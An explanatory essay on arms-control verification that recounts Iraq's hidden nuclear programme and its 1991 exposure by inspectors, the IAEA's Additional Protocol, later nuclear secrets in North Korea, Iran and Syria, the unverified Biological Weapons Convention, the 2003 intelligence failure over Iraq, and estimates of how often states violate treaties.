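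Scientists at Tuwaitha first separated uranium in January 1986, and larger machines began work there in the spring of 1988. In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to build a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and buried the power lines to conceal how much electricity the plant would use. Iraqi contractors built a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north of Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy bombed the other.

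| Work | Main sites | Plan | Position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Tuwaitha, Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat | 90 machines at Tarmiya, making 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | 8 machines at Tarmiya; about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium in total |
| Centrifuges | Rashdiya, Al Furat | 1,000 machines by 1994, making 10 kg a year | a few prototypes; factory unfinished |
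| Chemical enrichment | Tuwaitha | low-enriched uranium to feed Tarmiya | laboratory work and pilot plant designs |
| Gaseous diffusion | Tuwaitha, Rashdiya | low-enriched uranium to feed Tarmiya | cancelled in 1989 |
| Laser enrichment | Tuwaitha | research | little progress; downgraded in 1987 |
| Weapon design | Tuwaitha, Al Atheer, Al Qa Qaa | first bomb by summer 1991 | about a year behind schedule |

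The electromagnetic machines worked badly. In November 1990, their best month according to Iraq's 1991 declaration, the eight machines at Tarmiya produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what they should have made. One machine at Tuwaitha produced 7.3 grams of highly enriched uranium in 1989. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme, called this a trick to silence Jaffar's critics. Iraqi records are consistent with his account, because they show only one burst of such production.

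Iraq made faster progress with centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, because it had foreign help. In August 1988 Bruno Stemmler, a German centrifuge expert, brought secret design drawings to Baghdad. Another, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 40 carbon-fibre rotors and helped assemble the first prototype in 1990. About 20 Iraqis took training courses at a German company in 1989. They later said they had slipped into the company's classified areas and copied the layout of its centrifuge piping.

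Iraq stated that it formally decided in 1988 to build a weapon. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 centimetres wide, too large for the Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead 70 to 80 centimetres wide. There is no firm count of the programme's staff. The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, but that figure included people who may not have worked on weapons. Albright puts the number of key people at only a few hundred.

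### Secret work beside the declared reactors

Before 1991 the IAEA inspected two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha. Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these took up "not much more than a quarter of the site". Baute writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq developed most of its clandestine activities in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The larger separation machines, for example, were in Building 80. Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there, so inspectors had no reason under their procedures to go in.

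Iraq had also built high earth banks at Tuwaitha to protect it from air attack. A member of the 1991 effort said, in a recollection published by the American national laboratory PNNL, that inspectors did not know what was happening behind the banks.

Iraq also misused one of the reactors that inspectors visited. Without telling the IAEA, it put 46 home-made fuel pins into the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 reactor and later extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from them. Australia's representative called this a "cause for special concern" in a debate of the IAEA's Board of Governors, recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq replied that the amount was insignificant. Three grams is less than a two-thousandth of a significant quantity, and safeguards were never designed to catch a diversion that small. But inspectors had missed undeclared fuel in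 a reactor they knew well, and Iraq had learned how to separate plutonium.

### What foreign governments knew and missed

Several governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. In April 1991, a British minister answering a question in Parliament about contacts with the IAEA said that Britain had made its concerns about a covert programme known "on a number of occasions in various ways" (Hansard, 1991). He did not say when Britain had raised them or what evidence it had given. West German officials had also grown suspicious, and the German company cancelled a second series of courses for Iraqis in 1990.

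These governments seem to have known much less about how Iraq was making its material. Intelligence agencies had told the first inspectors, who left for Baghdad in May 1991, to look for centrifuges. RMI's *Lessons from Iraq* (2017) notes that nobody had known Iraq was even considering calutrons. Sensors could probably have detected the heat from working calutrons, but Iraq could have disguised the calutrons as an ordinary metal plant. Calutrons were easy to overlook because American engineers had abandoned them once they had a better method. During the war, coalition aircraft bombed Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat but not Rashdiya, the centre of centrifuge research, which suggests that the coalition did not know its importance.

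Governments passed on little of what they did know to the inspectors in Iraq. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's history says the IAEA optimistically expected national intelligence services to report undeclared work. But those services were reluctant to share information that might expose their sources, and inspectors could not have used it officially anyway.

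### The 1990 plan to use safeguarded fuel

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still years from making enough material for a bomb. The quickest source was the highly enriched reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, all of it under safeguards. In mid-August the leadership ordered scientists to divert this fuel. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, demanded a finished device by the end of February 1991.

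The table uses the quantities Iraq later declared. The last column is the mass of uranium multiplied by its enrichment, without subtracting what the reactors had already consumed.

| Fuel | Condition | Enrichment | Elements | Uranium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | fresh | 93% | 1 | 0.4 kg | 0.4 kg |
| French | slightly irradiated | 93% | 38 | 11.9 kg | 11.0 kg |
| Soviet | fresh | 80% | 68 | 13.7 kg | 11.0 kg |
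| Soviet | highly irradiated | 80% | 68 | 13.5 kg | 10.8 kg |
| Total | | 84% on average | 175 | 39.5 kg | about 33 kg |

One group at Tuwaitha was to dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium, and another was to turn it into metal. A group at Rashdiya was to use about 50 centrifuges to enrich the Soviet uranium further. The extraction equipment was ready just before 17 January 1991, when allied bombing began and destroyed the building. By then Iraqi technicians had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element but had not extracted any uranium.

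The February deadline was unrealistic. Iraq planned to process one element a day, so 175 would have taken almost six months. The centrifuge group did not plan to introduce uranium until July, and only about 20 of its 50 rotors were usable. Hamza said that designers also worked on a bomb that could use the uranium without further enrichment by centrifuge. Several inspectors later estimated that Iraq could have completed a device by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining design problems.

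Inspection might have caught the diversion before then, but with little time to spare. Hansard (1990) records a minister telling the British Parliament that the agency had checked the fuel in November 1990 and announced that it could account for everything. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that the Iraqis later admitted they had intended to start the diversion after that visit. On the usual schedule, inspectors would have returned in about May 1991.

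If the bombing had not happened and Iraq had begun processing the fuel on 17 January, starting with what was easiest to handle, it could have finished all 107 fresh and slightly irradiated elements by early May. These held about 22 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors arriving that month would have found more than half the fuel gone. By the later estimates, Iraq would then have been between a few weeks and seven months from having a bomb. Iraq could have delayed the visit, though a refusal would have been a warning. If Kamel's scientists had somehow met his deadline, the bomb would have been ready before the inspectors returned.

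Iraq did not touch this fuel until it was already in a crisis, which is some evidence that safeguards had deterred it. Before August 1990, a missing fuel element would have exposed a programme that Iraq had hidden for years. Once the country was under sanctions and facing a war, exposure would have done it little further harm. In the earlier calculation, the penalty *L* had become much smaller because Iraq was already suffering most of it anyway.

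Iraq may have been considering a diversion earlier. A 1987 Iraqi study of Tarmiya assumed the plant could start with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 per cent. Iraq had a safeguarded stock from Italy of almost exactly that size and enrichment. The study's author denied knowing about the stock, and Iraq never diverted it. Albright suspects that using safeguarded fuel was an option from the beginning, but no document confirms this.

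### How the 1991 inspections exposed the programme

Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons-usable material and related facilities. The IAEA could inspect those sites and any others that a new UN commission designated, and was to destroy or remove whatever Iraq could use for a weapon. Iraq had to accept stronger challenge inspections than any state had agreed to in a treaty.

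Iraq stated on 18 April 1991 that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, a uranium plant at Al Qaim and the material already under safeguards. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from IAEA reports, notes that the list omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and both centrifuge sites.

The first team of 35 people arrived in mid-May. They soon located most of the safeguarded fuel, some of which the Iraqis had buried in pits on farmland during the bombing. But many of the other wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha were empty. After the air raids, someone had damaged a few of them further, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets.

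American veterans of the wartime calutron project then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left. Together, this evidence explained what the inspectors had seen. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation.

In late June a second team traced the equipment to a military camp at Abu Ghraib. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. A few days later the team went unannounced to another camp, at Falluja. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others followed it onto a motorway, where they photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with the equipment only partly covered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

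On 7 July, facing a threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had not previously reported. On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. Australia's representative said this was the first such case in the history of the NPT.

Iraq still denied that it had worked on a weapon. In September a sixth inspection team, acting on intelligence, went to two buildings in central Baghdad that held many of the programme's papers. On 23 September Iraqi officials took most of the documents back by force and kept them for about six hours. They later said they had used the time to remove the weapon design group's reports. The next day the inspectors refused to give up another set of papers, and Iraqi guards would not let them leave a car park. The London Review of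 Books (1991) reported that 44 inspectors spent three days there in a bus, while television crews broadcast the confrontation around the world.

The inspectors kept the papers. One progress report described work on an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress the uranium, and on the neutron source that would start its chain reaction. In mid-October Iraq admitted that it had researched weapons. Inspectors later supervised the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and about 1,900 pieces of equipment, and in February 1994 the agency removed the last of the highly enriched fuel.

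Even with these powers, inspectors learned about the crash plan and the full extent of German help only after Kamel defected in August 1995, when Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. Defectors had identified Rashdiya in 1991, but Iraq continued to deny its importance. Baute argues that the agency had broadly uncovered the programme well before 1995. This is fair for the electromagnetic work, but less so for the centrifuges, which Albright considers Iraq's most successful route to bomb material.

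### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Published estimates differ by several years, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Material | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's 1988 plan | Iraq's own enriched uranium | first bomb by summer 1991 |
| Kamel's order of August 1990 | safeguarded fuel | a device by the end of February 1991 |
| Several inspectors, cited by Albright | safeguarded fuel | a device between mid-1991 and the end of the year |
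| David Kay and Jay Davis, former inspectors | Iraq's own enriched uranium | enough for one bomb between early 1992 and early 1993 |
| Albright | Iraq's own enriched uranium | enough for one bomb by 1995 |

Kay and Davis thought that when Iraq invaded Kuwait, it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for its first bomb. Their estimate comes from testimony by the Wisconsin Project (1993), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

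Many early estimates assumed that the machines at Tarmiya would work as designed. Jaffar had led inspectors to believe that he had solved most of the problems. The inspectors also misread an Iraqi figure of 35 per cent for the "availability" of the machines at Tuwaitha. The figure was the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected, but the inspectors took it to be the share of time that the machines ran at full output. Monthly reports seized in September 1991 suggest that in 1990 the machines effectively ran at full current for only about 15 per cent of the time.

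Albright's later date is more convincing because it takes these failures into account, but it is still a guess about a programme that was never completed. He assumed that Iraq would have had 2,500 working centrifuges by early 1997, but the head of the centrifuge programme told him that even 1,000 were unlikely before 1997 or 1998. Iraq was within months of a bomb only if it used the safeguarded fuel, and a warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken significantly longer.

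### Whether safeguards failed

The Wisconsin Project told Congress that the IAEA "did not, and never would have, detected" the Iraqi bomb, because it had not set up its inspections to do so. The agency had the legal authority to look harder. The safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material, and the negotiators had deliberately refused to limit it to what a state declared. Myron Kratzer, an American who had helped negotiate the standard agreement, reportedly asked what people had not understood about the word "all". The agency also had some reason to look harder, since Israel had bombed a reactor on suspicion of a weapons programme, newspapers had reported nuclear smuggling, and Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions.

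Canada's representative disagreed in the Board's debate of September 1991. He said that the standard agreement and the practices built on it were not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately tried to get around them. The inspectors had done their usual job well. They accounted for all the declared fuel in November 1990, and the agency did so again after the war, even though the Iraqis had moved and buried some of it.

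Both views are partly right. The agency used much less authority than the agreement gave it, so the legal design did not force it to ignore undeclared sites. But member governments had helped create that practice by resisting intrusive inspections and withholding intelligence, so they shared responsibility for the failure. Under this system, Iraq had a fairly high chance of being caught if it took declared fuel but almost no chance if it built new, undeclared facilities, as it did for nine years.

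Iraq's enrichment programme went undetected for about ten years after the decision to enrich uranium, or five after the first successful separation. This supports the claim that exposure takes years, but detection also depended heavily on where inspectors could go. Once they had access to undeclared sites and foreign intelligence, they took less than two months to force Iraq to admit the main enrichment programme. The Canadian representative warned that Iraq's defeat had made this possible, and that the agency might not have the same authority in a future case. The Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, gives inspectors some of that access in countries that accept it.

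## Repairs to inspection after 1991 and the false alarm of 2003

Iraq had shown that inspectors could account for all of a state's declared uranium and still miss a bomb programme. Over the next six years, the IAEA and its members changed nuclear inspections so that inspectors would also look for what a state had not declared. Negotiators also tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had, the opposite error to the one inspectors had made there in the 1980s.

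### From checking declarations to looking for omissions

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes the failure in Iraq mainly to the safeguards system itself. The IAEA could repair parts of that system without a new agreement. In 1992 its Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The Board also asked states to submit the design of a nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, whereas the old rule had let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began to use intelligence from member states and, later, commercial satellite images.

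The IAEA also adopted environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a cloth over a wall or a ventilation duct, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants shed such particles, which are very hard to clean up completely. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show whether the uranium is enriched and how highly. If a state has declared only natural uranium and a swab picks up a particle of highly enriched uranium, the state needs to explain where the particle came from.

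Other changes went beyond the existing agreements and needed each state's consent. A committee of member states negotiated them between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved them as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol takes on its duties in addition to those in its safeguards agreement.

| | Safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
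|---|---|---|
| Information | nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, manufacture and export of specialised equipment, future plans |
| Access at declared sites | agreed "strategic points" | any building on the site, in some cases at two hours' notice |
| Access elsewhere | special inspections, which states have resisted | any location the agency specifies, at 24 hours' notice, to take samples |
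| What the IAEA can conclude | the state has not diverted declared material | also that there is no sign of undeclared material or activities |

Under these rules Iraq would have had to describe every building at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to enter the one that held the large separation machines. The plant at Tarmiya would have been harder to find because it was not on a declared site, so someone would have had to suspect it first.

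The Protocol has limits that its negotiators accepted to reduce the burden on industry. As Rosenthal and colleagues point out, its equipment lists leave out everything that also has non-nuclear uses and everything needed to turn uranium into a weapon. States must report exports but not imports, and nobody systematically checks the reports. If a state cannot let inspectors into a location, it may try to satisfy them by other means, according to a 2002 IAEA booklet. Inspectors also cannot roam a country at will, because the agency's members insisted that the new access not be used mechanically or systematically.

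The agency now plans its work around the ways a state might cheat. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, including routes through a hypothetical secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. The agency gives the most inspection to routes that would take two years or less and to those that use the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

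### States outside the Protocol

On 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 states, while 47 others had safeguards agreements without it. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS. After a state joins, the IAEA needs time to evaluate whether all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It has concluded that this is so in 75 of these states, and is still evaluating 63.

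The states without an Additional Protocol in force matter more than their number suggests. In 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues counted only six NPT members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no Protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought it into force, but the other five have not. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil objects to making the Protocol a standard because the Protocol is voluntary and Brazil does not want voluntary measures to become legal duties.

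Saudi Arabia has not signed it either. A planned nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States would neither require it to sign nor stop it from enriching uranium, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, defended the inspection terms. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that they allow visits at as little as two hours' notice, but only to declared sites. Such visits would have missed Iraq's main plants, which were at undeclared sites.

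### Four nuclear secrets after the Gulf War

Four later cases give some idea of how well the repairs worked.

| Secret | What revealed it | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples, then American satellite images | safeguards agreement |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, 2002 | an Iranian exile group | safeguards agreement with the old 180-day rule |
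| Reactor in eastern Syria, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | safeguards agreement |
| Enrichment plant at Fordow, Iran, 2009 | Western intelligence | safeguards agreement; Iran and the IAEA disagreed about the design rule |

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this because one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate, about 5 per cent in one year and about 14 per cent in three. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the extraction took place. The inspectors' samples indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. The samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

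American satellite pictures then showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had tried to disguise. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, but the agency never resolved the discrepancy. Inspectors had found the false declaration within months of their first visits, but they could not make North Korea open the sites.

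In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, revealed at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building a large nuclear plant at Natanz. American intelligence had reportedly been watching the site already. Iran had not yet accepted the 1992 design rule, so it could lawfully build the plant in secret until 180 days before uranium arrived. Its breach was to test centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran. Iran renovated the building before it let inspectors take samples there in August 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted the tests that October.

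The Syrian reactor shows how much inspectors depend on what governments choose to share. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, but the United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, and it then refused further access. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* recounts that the IAEA's Board found Syria in breach of its obligations in 2011. The investigation stalled for more than a decade.

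The Syrian case was settled only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In July 2026 the new Syrian government told the IAEA about a hidden store. Inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and that the agency confirmed Israel's air strike 19 years earlier had hit a reactor.

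Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western governments knew. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later. Iran had accepted the 1992 design rule in 2003 but said in 2007 that it would go back to the old one, and the IAEA replied that Iran could not do so on its own. The governments exposed the plant before it had enriched any uranium.

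None of these states had the Protocol in force when its secret came out, so the four cases are weak evidence of how well the Protocol works. South Korea is a better test. In 2004, as it prepared its first declaration under the Protocol, it disclosed that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier. Iran applied the Protocol from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used their right of access under the Protocol to take samples at three undeclared places and found uranium particles at all of them, although Iran delayed two of the visits for months. Iranian nuclear files that Israeli agents had stolen in 2018 helped the inspectors decide where to look.

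Inspectors can use that right only while the state honours it. They have been unable to return to Iran's nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Murphy reported in September 2026 that the agency no longer knows what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had declared, enriched to as much as 60 per cent.

### Biological weapons without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate an inspection protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 they had a complete draft, under which states would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain high-risk laboratories. A permanent organisation would have visited some of these at random, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspect site.

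On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft even with changes. He argued that inspectors would learn little, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a legitimate one, and that their visits could expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. American officials also feared the text would weaken export controls. Without American support the negotiations collapsed.

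The first objection has some force, but visits can be useful even when they prove nothing, as the 1991 visits to Biopreparat's laboratories were. The worry about secrets was also real. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax, both for defensive research. Inspectors might have struggled to tell such work from a weapons programme.

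The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but few details have followed. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that software could compare states' annual reports with scientific papers, patents and purchasing records. An analyst could then ask, for example, why a laboratory that had published regularly suddenly stopped.

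Such a system would depend on what states choose to reveal. In the latest count, 113 states filed annual reports, but 74 kept theirs restricted, leaving 39 that the public can read. Software that relied on public records would therefore mostly flag questions about open countries and provide little information about secretive ones. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the use of AI for verification as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. A working group on strengthening the convention met in December 2025 but produced only draft reports, which recommended a new working group on compliance and verification.

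Since 2021 the US State Department has concluded in its compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite pictures of ten new buildings at the military institute in Sergiev Posad, the town formerly called Zagorsk. Some looked like laboratories for the most dangerous germs. As with the Soviet institutes before 1989, outsiders can photograph the buildings but cannot check what happens inside.

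### What governments claimed about Iraq, and what inspectors found

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and for four years foreign governments had little new information. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply with its disarmament obligations, and inspectors returned that month. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear inspections. A UN commission under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA when it missed Iraq's earlier nuclear programme, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

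American and British agencies had already reached their main conclusions. A US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear claim. A British government dossier published the month before said that Iraqi forces could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

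| Subject | American and British claims | UN inspectors by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | programme under way again; a bomb probably between 2007 and 2009 | no sign of a revival | programme ended in 1991 |
| Imported aluminium tubes | for centrifuges | probably for rockets | for rockets |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq had tried to buy it | documents about a deal with Niger were not authentic | no evidence of attempts after 1991 |
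| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tonnes of agents | a few empty warheads; old stocks unaccounted for | stockpile destroyed in 1991; a few old shells left |
| Biological weapons | active programme with mobile laboratories | no evidence of mobile laboratories | weapons plans abandoned by 1996 |

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that after three months his teams had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix was more guarded. In January he had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he could not account for large amounts of anthrax and nerve agent it had made before 1991. He had also warned the Council not to assume that weapons existed because they were unaccounted for. By March Iraq was cooperating more and had begun to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but Blix said the remaining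 tasks would take months. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

The United States then sent its own investigators. The Iraq Survey Group had unlimited access to occupied Iraq, as the Acronym Institute notes. Its first head, David Kay, had led inspections there in 1991. In October 2003 he reported that he had found remnants of programmes, including a network of secret laboratories, but no weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the group's conclusions in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004).

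Iraq still posed some danger. According to a passage quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Saddam Hussein wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. But the American and British governments had gone to war over weapons they said Iraq already had, not over his intention to rebuild them.

### Why the truth was hard to believe

Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, largely because it had secretly destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, to hide how many it had made. It kept no complete records of the destruction. It also denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. When Iraqi officials later told the truth about the missing stocks, they had little evidence to support it. In early 2003 they offered to test the soil where they said they had poured out anthrax and nerve agent, but such tests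 could hardly show how much had been poured there.

After defecting in 1995, Hussein Kamel told UN officials that all the weapons were gone. Governments emphasised what he revealed about past programmes but gave little weight to this statement.

Analysts also read signs of compliance as signs of concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, by then Secretary of State, played the Security Council a recording of Iraqi officers arranging to remove the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions. American military historians who later studied captured records concluded that the regime had been trying to make sure it was complying. Saddam made such misreadings more likely because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

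A state's bad record limits how much a fruitless inspection should lower suspicion. Suppose that three months of inspection have a 60 per cent chance of finding hidden weapons if they exist, and that the inspectors find nothing. An analyst who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the state had weapons should lower that estimate to about 29 per cent, while one who began at 90 per cent should lower it only to about 78 per cent. If the second analyst also thinks the state hides weapons so well that inspectors would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding them, the estimate should fall only to about 88 per cent.

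The intelligence agencies' mistake about Iraq's weapons was only partly excusable. Robert Jervis, who wrote about it in 2006, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. But inspectors had checked specific claims about tubes, uranium purchases and suspect sites, and many had turned out to be wrong. Each wrong claim should have reduced confidence in the sources behind the rest. The main source for the mobile laboratories was a defector in Germany whom American officers had hardly met, and he later admitted that he had made the story up.

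### Missed violations and false alarms

Guarding against a failure like that of 1991 raises the risk of one like that of 2003, and vice versa. An inspectorate that accuses states on slight evidence will miss few cheats but accuse many honest states, and one that waits for proof will do the reverse. In a hypothetical case, suppose an inspectorate investigates 100 suspicious sites, 10 of which hide forbidden work.

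| Evidence required | Violations found | Violations missed | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Moderate | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Strong | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The best standard depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a false accusation. If a missed violation does ten times as much, the three standards, from slight to strong evidence, lead to 28, 36 and 51 units of harm, so the inspectorate should act on slight evidence. If the two errors do equal harm, the totals are 19, 9 and 6, and it should wait for strong evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders gave great weight to the harm of missing a weapons programme and much less to the harm of a false accusation. The false accusation they made led to a war that killed well over 100,000 people.

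Better access can reduce both missed violations and false accusations. Suppose the inspectorate uses slight evidence only to decide where to send a team. It visits all 27 suspect sites, confirms 8 of the 9 real violations and clears 16 of the 18 innocent sites. In total, it misses two violations and makes two false accusations, fewer of each than under the moderate standard. The Additional Protocol should work this way, because inspectors can take swabs at a building they have questions about before anyone makes an accusation. Visits help less with biological weapons, since they may not settle what a laboratory is for. In Iraq, inspectors were already disproving some of the claims when the invasion ended their visits.

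## How often states cheat and how long exposure takes

The whaling fraud, the Soviet germ weapons, the Krasnoyarsk radar and Iraq's bomb programme can show how cheating develops but not how common it is, because historians study all four as examples of cheating. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to count the treaties that states kept as well as the ones they broke, and then allow for undiscovered violations.

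### Hidden violations and famous failures

Suppose researchers study 100 treaties and find exposed violations in 10 of them. If only half of all violations come to light, about 20 per cent of the treaties were broken. This estimate depends heavily on the share of violations that comes to light.

| Violations that come to light | Treaties with an exposed violation | True share of broken treaties |
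|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 10% | 40% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Recent treaties also seem to have been violated less often than they were, because exposure takes time. If a hidden violation has a 7 per cent chance of exposure each year, about a fifth of violations come to light within three years and about half within ten. False alarms make violations seem more common than they are. If 2 of the 10 apparent violations were mistakes, the other 8 would imply a true share of 16 per cent at the middle rate of exposure.

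Specialists can mistake hidden cheating for compliance. In the spring of 1993, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes wrote in *On Compliance* that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with its quotas, and that whale numbers had crashed because the quotas were too high. Later that year, Yablokov revealed that the Soviet Union had reported false catch figures.

Governments may also keep quiet about violations they know of, as Norway did over whaling. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the US government is slow to accuse other countries of violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is true, a count of official accusations will understate the number of violations.

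Memory has the opposite bias, because people remember famous violations more readily than compliance. An essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, begins, "The history of arms control agreements is the history of violations." It lists German, Japanese, Italian, Soviet, Iraqi, Syrian, Libyan and North Korean breaches, but does not count the states that kept the same treaties. If a reader can recall 8 of the 10 treaties with an exposed violation but only 8 of the other 90, half of the treaties recalled will be broken ones, even though the true share in the example is 20 per cent.

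### What wider counts show

The rate also depends on what researchers count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that sought nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The treaty has had about 185 such members, so fewer than 4 per cent are known to have cheated in this way. If researchers counted treaties instead of states, however, the NPT would simply count as violated.

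In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether joining the NPT makes a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, explains their method. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely that country was to have joined the treaty. They then paired very similar observations in which one country was a member and the other was not. In this matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

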